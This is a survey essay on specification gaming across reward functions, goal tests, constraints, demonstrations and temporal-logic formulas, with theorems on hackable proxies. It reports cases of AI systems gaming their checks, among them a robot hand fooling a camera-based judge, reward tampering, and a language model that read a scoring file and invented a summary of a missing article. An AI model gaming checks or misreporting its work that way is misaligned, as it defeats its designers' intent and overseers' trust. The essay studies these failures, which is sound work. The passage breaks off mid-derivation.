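# Do goals, constraints, demonstrations and formal specifications escape specification gaming?

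## What a task specification is and what it means to game one

Specification gaming is behaviour by an artificial intelligence (AI) system that satisfies the task as its designers wrote it but defeats what they wanted. The *specification* is whatever defines what counts as doing the task. It can be a score to maximise, a target state, a limit, a logical formula, a set of recorded examples or a sentence in English. The *intent* is what the designers wanted, whether or not anybody wrote it down. A *checker* (a program, a sensor or a person) determines in practice whether the system has met the specification. The system finds its behaviour by search or learning, trying many courses of action and keeping those that score well or pass, so it can exploit a loophole that nobody programmed in.

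*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind, reported a collection of around 60 cases. The best known come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This suggests that the rewards may be at fault, and raises the question of whether a task stated as a goal, a constraint, a formula or a set of examples would leave less to exploit.

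### A robot arm and two bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, since random movement almost never produces one. So the team added smaller rewards for bringing the fingers to the first brick (0.125) and for grasping it (0.25), compared with 1 for the stack. The grasping reward depended on the brick's height above the table. While the team was still adjusting these rewards, the arm learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over.

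Popov and colleagues blame "the wrong reference point on the brick" and leave it there. In the retelling by Krakovna and colleagues, the reference point was the bottom face of a red block, and the agent earned reward for the height of that face when it was not touching the block. The intended result was the red block on top of a blue one. (The two accounts differ a little. The grasping reward in the 2017 paper is a yes-or-no test, 3 cm or more above the table, while the 2020 essay describes a reward for height as such. The later version is simpler to reason about.)

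Let *b* be the height of the red block's bottom face, and suppose both blocks have height *H*. When the red block stands on the table, *b* = 0. Stacking it on the blue block raises *b* to *H*. Turning it upside down on the table also raises *b* to about *H*, so the flip earns about the same reward as stacking and is much easier.

### The forms a specification can take

A *reward function* r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. For the arm, the state includes the joint angles and the positions of the bricks, and an action sets the speeds of the joints. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], which is the average total reward over many attempts. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, which further favors the flip because it earns its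 reward sooner.

A *goal predicate* is a yes-or-no test on the state, f: S → {0, 1}, and the task is to reach any state where f(s) = 1. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed training robots on such tests, partly in reaction to the brick-stacking work, whose score had five terms that needed careful weighting. When the task was to move an object, their test passed if the object was within a tolerance ε of the target position. For training, they converted the test into a reward of −1 for every step on which it failed. A predicate may also ignore part of the state. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) lists which coordinates count towards success, so its position test for a cube passes whichever way the cube is facing.

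A *constraint* is a condition that behaviour must keep to while the system pursues something else. The standard form adds a cost function c(s, a), and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the problem as maximising J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. Because the limit applies to the expected cost, individual attempts can exceed it. If an attempt costs 1 when it ends with the block upside down, and d is 0.1, then a policy that flips the block in one attempt out of ten complies. Stricter versions require the cost to stay under the limit at every step. A common way to solve the expected-cost version is to train on the combined reward r − λc, adjusting the weight λ until the limit holds.

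A *formal specification* states the task in a logic with exact meaning. Much of the work with learning systems uses linear temporal logic, which builds formulas from true-or-false facts such as "the red block is on the blue block". *SpecRLBench* (2026) defines the two operators that matter most here. F φ ("eventually") requires φ to hold at least once in the future, and G φ ("always") requires it at every step from now on. Another operator, φ U ψ, means "φ until ψ". *Jaxolotl* (2026) gives "eventually reach the goal while avoiding obstacles" as a typical task. A learning system given a formula generally looks for the policy most likely to satisfy it, so it is again maximizing a number.

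*Demonstrations* are recorded examples of the task being done. A system can copy them, infer the demonstrator's goal from them, or use them as a starting point for further training. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) uses them as a starting point for training a simulated 24-joint hand. A small number of human demonstrations cut the practice the hand needed to the equivalent of a few hours on a robot. In the brick example, recordings of people stacking bricks contain no flips, so an arm that only imitates them has no obvious way to learn one, but an arm that starts from the recordings and then trains on *b* may still do so.

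The last kind of specification is an *instruction in ordinary language*, such as "put the red block on the blue one". It can leave out much that a formula would have to spell out, since any English speaker knows that turning a block over is not putting it on another. But something still has to decide whether the system succeeded, and if that is a program reading *b*, turning the block over will still count as success.

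### Restating the task

The table compares the actual result of the flip, where the red block ended up upside down beside the blue one, with several restatements of the task.

| Form | The task restated | Does the flip pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal predicate | *b* ≥ *H* | Yes |
| Goal predicate | The centre of the red block is within ε of the spot above the blue block | No |
| Goal predicate | The red block's top face is above its bottom face, and its bottom face is aligned with the blue block's top | No |
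| Constraint | Maximise *b*; expected number of knocks to the blue block at most d | Yes |
| Constraint | Maximise *b*; expected number of steps with the red block upside down at most 0 | No |
| Formula | F (*b* ≥ *H*): at some point the bottom face is high | Yes |
| Formula | F G (*b* ≥ *H*): from some point on, it stays high | Yes |
| Formula | F G (on blue and upright) | No |

In any restatement where *b* is the only measure of success, flipping the block still succeeds. Adding "always" to the formula does not help, because a block lying upside down stays that way. Some restatements exclude the flip, but only because someone added a condition on position or orientation, which could equally well have gone into a reward function.

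Excluding the flip is not enough to specify the task. A red block placed upside down on the blue one would still pass the test on the block's centre. Under the constraint against being upside down, the arm can still stand the block on its end, which lifts the middle of its bottom face higher than stacking would if the block is more than twice as long as it is tall. The third line of the table is the fuller description suggested by Krakovna and colleagues, who note that it is easy to miss one of its criteria. A block can meet even this description while the gripper is still holding it in place, and the designer may or may not have intended to allow that.

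### Where the gap opens

The flip came from an error in the *statement*, since the simulator behaved normally and the height reading was accurate. The designers had asked for a quantity that goes up when a block is lifted but also when it is turned over. Such a quantity is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that matches the intent in some situations and not in others. The tendency of a proxy to fail once somebody optimizes for it is called Goodhart's law.

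A statement can also fail because it relies on false assumptions about the world the system acts in. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which its designer had assumed the simulated physics would prevent. They argue that simulator bugs are only the most visible instance of this problem, and that a system set to optimise traffic might exploit a security hole in the routing software that its designers never considered. Designers seldom write such assumptions down, but the brick paper states one when describing its grasping reward: a brick 3 cm above the table "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". Constraints depend on assumptions too. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the limit on cost applies under the true behaviour of the environment, which the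 learner does not know.

The remaining place is the *checker*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, describes a 2017 experiment in which a person watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. "Grasp the object" was the right request and the physics was ordinary, but the judge had only one camera angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. The brick-stacking arm avoided this problem because the simulator supplied exact brick positions. On a real robot, Popov and colleagues note, finding those positions takes extra instruments, and instruments can be fooled. An extreme form of the same problem is what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, where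 a system alters the stored reward or the preferences of the people it serves.

Cases like these last ones don't fit the usual definition very well. A hand hovering in front of a camera may convince the person checking, but it does not meet even the literal request to grasp something. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a definition that fits better, under which an action games the specification if it scores highly on the evaluation and developers or users did not intend it. One of the paper's tests gave language models a folder of small jobs in which one file was empty, and warned them that a loose check would look only for a correctly formatted answer to every job. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model from Anthropic, read the scoring file and then made up a summary of the missing article.

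The borders between these categories are not sharp. Dharna and colleagues use a coarser division, between flawed rewards and under-constrained environments, and they concede that the line is fuzzy because the two jointly specify the task. The flip could also be described as a false assumption that blocks stay the right way up. Cases can be sorted reasonably well by whether the repair was to rewrite the request, correct a belief about the world, or give the checker a better view. The flip plainly required rewriting the request.

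### What gaming is not

When Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for the finished stack, it waved about for 7.5 seconds and stacked nothing. This was ordinary incompetence, because the arm met neither the specification nor the intent. The same team also saw an arm that could grasp the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. Although this arm also failed to stack, it was gaming the specification, because it collected reward by holding on to the brick.

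Specification gaming is harder to distinguish from cases where a system learns the wrong aim from a correct specification. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin. In training, heading for the end of the level worked just as well, and the agent learned to do that instead. In a level where the coin is elsewhere, the agent runs past it and scores nothing, whereas a system that games its specification scores well. An arm trained only with the red block on the left might likewise learn to put the left-hand block on the right-hand one. Both problems can occur in one system, when the designers specify the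 goal badly and the system then generalises badly from it.

Surprise alone doesn't show that a specification has been gamed, either. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a pivotal move that astonished expert players. The move came from the same sort of search that turned the block over, but it satisfied both the specification and the designers' intent, which was to win. Krakovna and colleagues place gaming and inventive solutions like this one on a single spectrum and acknowledge that they have no objective way to tell them apart, so the judgment depends on knowing what the designer wanted.

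### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Many writers say "reward hacking" where others say "specification gaming", but not all of them mean the same thing by it. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two uses. In one, a system in training earns high reward through behaviour its developers would not have wanted to reward, as the brick-flipping arm did. In the other, a finished model cheats on a task given to it in words. In the essay's example, a model is asked for a nature haiku and told that it will be scored on syllables and nature words, and it begins "Tree tree tree tree tree". NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term both to training and to released models.

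The two often occur together, because training that rewards cheating produces models that cheat. But either can occur without the other. A chatbot that learns to flatter because human raters liked flattery has exploited its training reward without cheating on any task a user set. The essay also cites experiments in which models began to cheat after training on documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward to reinforce the cheating. So catching a model cheating at run time is not, by itself, evidence that its training reward was at fault.

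## The view that any imperfect specification can be gamed

One view is that an imperfect specification can be gamed whatever form it takes. A reward function, a goal test, a constraint and a formula each leave out some of what the designer wants, and a hard enough search will find behaviour that exploits the omission. The brick-stacking arm fits this view, since turning the block over satisfied every version of the task that measured success only by the height *b*.

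Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state the view in general terms in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that an evaluator reduces an output with many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a single score. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore receive the same score. They apply this to human ratings and AI judges, but also to unit tests and mathematics checkers, which developers often assume are robust. They conclude that the "core instability is not the specific reward source".

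They offer this as a hypothesis, but it is incomplete. Compression does no harm when the outputs that share a score are equally good. For example, a test of a cube's position can safely ignore which way the cube faces if nobody minds. So the view also requires a reason to think that a search will settle on bad outputs rather than good ones with the same score.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

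The usual reason for this view is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down when somebody relies on them "for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M, and permits only states where M is at least some threshold c. This rule is a goal predicate of the same form as *b* ≥ *H*, and the model does not require a system that maximises reward. Manheim and Garrabrant add that combining several metrics and restrictions leads to similar dynamics.

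The *regressional* variant comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, states with a high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. For example, if G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, a state with an M of 4 has an expected G of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is fairly mild, because in their model a higher threshold still brings a higher expected G, though less than the metric suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes it as probably the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can correct for the expected error.

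In the *extremal* variant, selection reaches unusual states where the usual relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so measured speed stops predicting damage in the same way. The *causal* variant arises when someone intervenes and breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades instead of teaching. The *adversarial* variant involves another agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed the snakes.

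The flipped block is closest to a cobra effect. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a regulator rewards an agent based on a metric, and the agent finds another cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as constant. For the robot arm, that cause was the block's orientation.

Goodhart's law does not imply that optimising a proxy always ends badly, though it may often do so. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the goal and the measure, especially on how common very large gaps are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a benign case in which optimisation stays useful because extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors.

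### A thousand plans that pass

How a system chooses among plans that pass a test can matter even when nearly all of them are fine. Suppose 1,000 plans pass a goal test. Of these, 990 do the task as intended, which takes at least 10 steps, and the other 10 exploit a loophole and take 3 steps. A system that picks a passing plan at random games the test 1% of the time, while one that picks the shortest games it every time.

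Between these extremes, the risk rises with the amount of search. Suppose a system draws passing plans at random, with replacement, and keeps the shortest. With the same test throughout, its chance of ending up with a loophole is about 10% after 10 draws, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. *Embedded Agency* similarly contrasts "typical" outputs, which avoid the extremal kind of failure, with the results of "optimizing too hard".

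The goal test in this example doesn't depend on the plan's length, but training usually favours short plans. With a discount factor of 0.95, success on step 3 is worth 0.86 and success on step 10 is worth 0.60. The reward of −1 per step that Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their robots also favours the quicker plan.

If the 10 loophole plans instead took 30 steps each and some intended plan took 10, the shortest plan would be an intended one, and choosing it would be safer than choosing at random. But there is a reason to expect loopholes to be short. An intended plan must pass the written test and also meet some unwritten requirements, and each extra requirement can rule out plans but never add any. So the shortest passing plan is never longer than the shortest intended plan, and it is shorter whenever meeting the unwritten requirements takes extra steps. The same reasoning applies to energy,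 money or computing time, however the designers wrote the test.

Removing loopholes one at a time reduces the random chooser's risk much more than the optimiser's. If the designers find and block 9 of the 10, the random chooser's risk falls to about 0.1%, but the optimiser still picks a loophole because the remaining one is the shortest passing plan. Alignment researchers call such a substitute the nearest unblocked strategy.

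### Why almost no imperfect reward is completely safe

The example assumes that loopholes exist. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give conditions under which they must exist. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) but J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If one is the true reward and the other a proxy, a system can raise its proxy score by switching to a policy that is worse under the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable.

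In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values the three rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the proxy also rewards cleaning the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things that together matter no more than any single thing it includes.

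This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads has an expected score of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Theorem 1 generalises the problem to any environment with finitely many states and actions. A reward function is *trivial* if every policy earns the same reward, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically. A set of policies contains an *open set* if at least one policy in it stays in the set under every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. If the available policies contain an open set, then two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on those policies must be equivalent.

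The proof uses the linearity of expected reward in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let F_π(s, a) be the discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. Then J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F_π(s, a), so each reward function defines one uphill direction in the space of these visit counts. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some step increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other, and this step can be made small enough to stay inside an open set. Non-trivial rewards avoid this only if they have the same uphill direction, in which case they rank all policies the same way.

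Skalse and colleagues show that considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the set of policies within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the optimum also contains an open set. So does the set of policies that are nearly, but not fully, deterministic.

The situation is better for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. According to Theorem 2, every true reward then has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. The original statement required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a minor correction, adding that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, a second reward function can only rank them the same way (equivalent), the opposite way (hackable) or level (trivial), so no suitable proxy exists.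 A more practical difficulty is that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't tell which proxy is safe, even though the theorem guarantees that one exists.

### How much harm an omission does

Hackability is a strict standard because even a loss of one millionth counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* when the loss is large. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. Their example is a content recommendation system whose designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

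Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, and the system optimises only the first two, revenue and engagement. The total peaks at 20, when all four reach 5. But the proxy can keep improving until the attributes are at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing a fixed proxy that omits some attributes eventually drives true value below any given level, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proxy must be continuous and increase with every attribute it mentions, and the system must push it as high as it will go. Changing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure under some further technical conditions.

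Other forms of specification may not meet the condition that the proxy keeps increasing. A goal test such as "revenue and engagement are both at least 5" gives no further credit after a pass, so it creates no incentive to drain the other attributes to reach 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. But the state 5, 5, 0 and 0 also passes, with a total of only 10, because the test sets no minimum for the other attributes.

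Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The person can revise the proxy as the world changes, or the system can hold constant every attribute the proxy omits. The second remedy is in effect a constraint, and they concede that it is hard to impose when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) also covers errors other than omission. It cites a criticism by Neth that a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be too simple. In one of the paper's models, the world has finitely many states, each with a human value from 0 to 1, and the proxy may be wrong about a fraction of them. If no state has a value of exactly 1, a single error is enough for catastrophe, because the proxy can assign 1 to the worst state. For example, a railway junction with two switches has four settings, and the proxy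 is right about three of them but gives 1.0 to the one in which two trains crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and the designers would have to get every one right to rule out a catastrophic proxy.

The result is less bleak if people regard many states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to rate every perfect state too low and also put one of the worst states at the top. In a world of 1,000 states, 400 of them perfect, this takes 401 errors (provided that human values have at least three levels). A proxy counts as catastrophic here only if every kind of optimiser brings human value to its minimum as optimisation grows without limit. A proxy that isn't catastrophic can still lead to poor outcomes.

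*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a model from the economics of employment, in which workers neglect tasks their employers cannot measure. Wang and Huang assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that its effort is limited. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of all the dimensions, with extra weight on the evaluated ones. It therefore puts too little effort into the others, at least when effort pays off similarly across dimensions.

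The size of the distortion depends on how strongly evaluation influences the agent. Suppose two dimensions are equally important, evaluation covers only one, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If evaluation and the designer's real aims influence the agent equally, it puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated dimension instead of 50%, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If evaluation has 90% of the influence, that dimension gets 99% of the effort and the loss is about 23%. Some distortion is inevitable under these assumptions, but it may be small.

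Wang and Huang expect specification gaming to grow as agents acquire more tools. Their fifth assumption is that interacting pairs of tools add dimensions of quality, such as whether one tool's output is suitable input for the other. If every pair interacts, and each tool and each pair adds one dimension, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluation with five checks per tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

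All of this assumes that evaluation is incomplete. Wang and Huang accept that their framework does not apply when evaluation covers every dimension, which they call "technically possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI". This is a substantial concession to anyone who thinks formal specifications can escape gaming, at least for narrow tasks.

### A correct specification and a wrong model of the world

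Even with a perfect specification, a system can behave in unintended ways if it plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Rewriting the task as a goal would not have changed the physics that the simulated robot exploited when it slid instead of walking.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of Theorem 1 for a system that has the correct reward but compares policies using the wrong probabilities for what happens after each action. If the available policies contain an open set, then the true environment and the model rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they agree on the entire ranking or one of them ranks all policies equally. Expected reward is not linear in these probabilities, so the proof needs a new method, which compares the directions in which small changes to a policy improve its value in the environment and in the model. For finite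 sets of policies, the conditions in the corrected Theorem 2 no longer guarantee a safe and non-trivial alternative.

The paper also gives a bound that designers could use. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured by total variation distance. Then the environment and the model cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in each direction, provided that the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

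H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 1% and ε = 1, this gives a horizon of 11 steps. Reducing the model's error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so a model that is a hundred times more accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

### How far the theorems reach beyond rewards

These results mostly apply to goals too, although most of them concern reward functions and a defender of goals or formulas might object that they don't apply. A system can be given a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal state, which ends the attempt, and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, its expected reward is exactly the probability of reaching the goal. Two different goal tests then correspond to two reward functions, which Theorem 1 covers under its usual assumptions.

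For example, suppose the designers want the red block upright on the blue one but write the test as *b* ≥ *H*. An arm that always flips the block passes the written test with probability 1 and the intended test with probability 0. An arm that stacks the block properly nine times out of ten, and otherwise drops it on the table, scores 0.9 on both tests, so the written test ranks it below the arm that flips.

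The formula F φ ("eventually φ") works the same way. Many formulas about the order of events also reduce to reaching a goal, once the state includes a record of what has happened. Constrained training often uses the combined reward r − λc, which is an ordinary reward function for any fixed λ.

Whether the theorem applies to demonstrations depends on how the system uses them. It applies if the system infers a reward function from them and then optimises it, but a system that only copies what it has seen is not searching for the policy with the highest reward. Skalse and colleagues do not claim that their result covers every form of specification. They list imitation learning, constrained reinforcement learning and methods that limit how hard a system searches as possible alternatives to optimising a reward.

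### Pass/fail tests on whole policies

A goal test applies to states. A designer could instead test whole policies, for instance by certifying some and rejecting the rest, and here the conclusion changes. (The derivation below is the author's own working from the definition of hackability, not a published result.)

Let S be the set of policies that pass, and let J(π) be the true value of policy π. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The test is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the test but has a lower true value. Since the only possible scores are 1 and 0, a policy can score higher only if it passes and the other fails. So S is unhackable exactly when

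J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every π in S and every π′ outside S.

In other words, every policy that passes must be at least as good as every policy that fails. S must then contain every policy whose true value is above some cut-off c, none whose value is below c, and possibly some whose value is exactly c.

Such sets exist even when policies may randomise freely. If the true value is the probability of stacking the block properly, then "stacks properly on at least 90% of attempts" defines one. Theorem 1 does not rule it out, because the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and so is not linear in the visit counts. The form of the specification therefore matters in principle, because a pass/fail test on policies can be unhackable without reproducing the whole true ranking, whereas a non-trivial reward function on the same policies cannot.

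Such a test is hard to find. The cleaning robot has eight fixed plans, which allow 254 tests that pass at least one plan and fail at least one. Only 15 of these are unhackable: 1 that passes only the three-room plan, 7 that also pass some or all of the two-room plans, and 7 that pass all of those and some or all of the one-room plans. "At least two rooms are clean" is one of the 15, but "the attic is clean" isn't, because cleaning the attic alone passes and cleaning the other two rooms fails. Designers don't choose tests at random, so 15 in 254 is not their chance of success. But to choose correctly, they must know on which side of c each policy's true value falls. They don't need a full ranking, but if they knew this much about the true values, they would hardly need a proxy.

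Even when a test is unhackable, a system can pass it with a loophole. In the example of the 1,000 plans, suppose the intended plans are worth 1, while the loopholes and the failing plans are all worth 0. No passing plan is worse than any failing plan, so the test is unhackable. Yet a system that picks the shortest passing plan still returns a loophole every time, because the definition only compares passing plans with failing ones and leaves open which passing plan the system chooses. If the preference for short plans counts as part of what the system optimises, the loopholes rank above the intended plans and the combined specification is hackable.

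### Hackable does not mean hacked

A hackable specification may not fail in practice. Hackability requires only that switching from one available policy to another would raise the proxy score but lower the true value, and a learner may never find such a switch. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which a system optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest that future work should consider how likely a learner is to encounter each policy.

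The cleaning robot that earns reward for the attic and the bedroom illustrates the difference. Its proxy is hackable once the robot may toss a coin to decide what to clean, but the proof compares a robot that cleans the attic half the time with one that cleans only the kitchen. A learner that maximises the proxy will clean both the attic and the bedroom instead, which is worth at least 2 of the 3 points its owner cares about.

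## The view that goals, constraints and formal languages are safer than rewards

The theorems about hackable rewards don't rule out the more practical view that some forms of specification might give designers fewer chances to write a bad one, even if a hard enough search could game every imperfect specification. People who prefer goals, constraints and formal languages to rewards argue that a designer who sets limits has no weights to balance, and that a system has no reason to continue once it has met its goal. They also argue that a formula has an exact meaning, which makes it possible to prove that a system satisfies it.

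### Limits instead of penalties

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested the claim about weights on simulated characters of the kind that video games use. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, keeping off lava 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. The usual way to train this is to subtract a penalty from the reward at every step that breaks a rule:

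R′ = R − w₁·[not looking] − w₂·[in lava] − w₃·[out of energy]

Each bracket equals 1 if its description fits the current step and 0 otherwise. R gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a small reward for getting closer. If a rule's weight is too low, the agent ignores the rule, and if it is too high, the agent neglects the goal.

The team tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With only the marker rule, all seven agents obeyed it and several also navigated well. With the lava rule added, two of the 49 agents obeyed both rules and did the task well. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents obeyed every rule and did the task well.

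Roy and colleagues then stated the limits directly. They defined a cost for each behaviour that is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, so the average cost is the share of time the agent spends on it. The marker rule becomes a limit of 0.10 on the average cost of not looking at the marker. As is usual with constraints, the learner still trains on the reward minus weighted costs, but it adjusts the weights (the Lagrange multipliers) itself. A multiplier rises while its behaviour exceeds the limit and falls once the behaviour is back under it. The designer chooses only the limit, which is an easily understood percentage of time.

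Limits can also specify behaviour that fixed weights would not single out. Suppose one policy earns more reward but spends 2% of its steps in lava, while another earns less and spends none there. If these are the only two options, the best choice under a 1% limit is to mix them about equally. With a fixed penalty, one of the two is always at least as good as any mixture.

The method worked well when the agent had one rule. With five rules (the other two were a speed limit and a limit on time off the ground), the agent obeyed all of them but failed the navigation task entirely. Training had got stuck in behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a rule. This wasn't specification gaming, since the agent was also doing badly on the main reward it was supposed to maximise. The team added a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the agent then met every limit and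 did the task. It learned fastest when the multiplier on the new constraint also boosted the main reward, which gives credit for partial progress. The same approach, with four rules, worked on a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and jump-pads.

The comparison favours limits, but the result of 0 out of 343 overstates their advantage. Each penalty agent trained for 3 million steps, compared with 10 million for the five-rule agents, and the search tried only seven values per weight, so it may have missed good weights. More importantly, setting weights automatically only removes mistakes about weights. Somebody still has to define "looking at the marker", which in these experiments meant that the marker fell within a fixed cone in front of the agent. Roy and colleagues did not test whether an agent could satisfy such definitions in ways they hadn't intended.

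### A goal that can be finished

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 17 researchers, makes the claim about stopping. It excludes specifications that can always be satisfied a little more, so that a system can "completely satisfy the specification in order to relieve optimisation pressure". This might help with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, because once it met a pass/fail target, it would have no reason to keep reducing the attributes that its proxy omits.

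Whether the pressure stops depends on how the system uses the goal. A system that accepts the first plan it expects to work stops searching once it finds one. But a learning system usually looks for the policy *most likely* to reach the goal, so it can keep looking for improvements. It can raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9% by checking its work again, and raise it further by keeping away anyone who might knock the blocks over. Requiring success "with probability at least 99%" restores a stopping point, and probabilistic versions of temporal logic can express this requirement.

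Besides goals, Dalrymple and colleagues allow reward functions that have an upper bound. So the upper bound matters to them, rather than the choice of goals over rewards, and a designer who prefers rewards can get the same benefit by bounding them.

### What a formula means to a learner

Researchers adopted formal languages partly to prevent reward hacking. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, mention an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears up, so it may learn to make messes first. In their method, the designer instead writes a formula, such as "eventually reach the goal and stay there, and always keep clear of both obstacles". A fixed rule then converts the formula into a score called the *robustness degree*. The score is positive if the robot's path satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size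 shows by how much. For "eventually s < 10", a path that goes from s = 11 to s = 5 scores the larger of 10 − 11 = −1 and 10 − 5 = 5, which is 5.

In simulation, arms trained on this score did better than arms trained on hand-written rewards, but Li and colleagues measured performance by the robustness degree itself, which only the first group had been trained to raise. The sign of the score shows whether an attempt satisfied the formula, but a policy with a higher average score can still violate the formula more often. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a margin of 0.1, while another satisfies it by 1 on 60% of attempts and violates it by 0.5 on the other 40%. The second policy has an average score of 0.4, so a learner that maximises the average will choose it over the policy that always satisfies the formula.

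In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) wanted a logic for a different reason. They think of a reward function as a program and the environment as its input, and they want the same program to work on every input. Their main example is a reward function that doesn't work in every environment.

An agent can reach a goal by two routes. The first always passes through a bad state for one step (it bumps into a table, say). The second usually avoids bad states, but with probability p it traps the agent in one forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state at all, so the second route is right for any p below 1. Now let the goal pay 1, let each step in a bad state cost r, and let the discount factor be 0.8. Being trapped then costs as much as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 immediate bumps, and the agent prefers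 the second route only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

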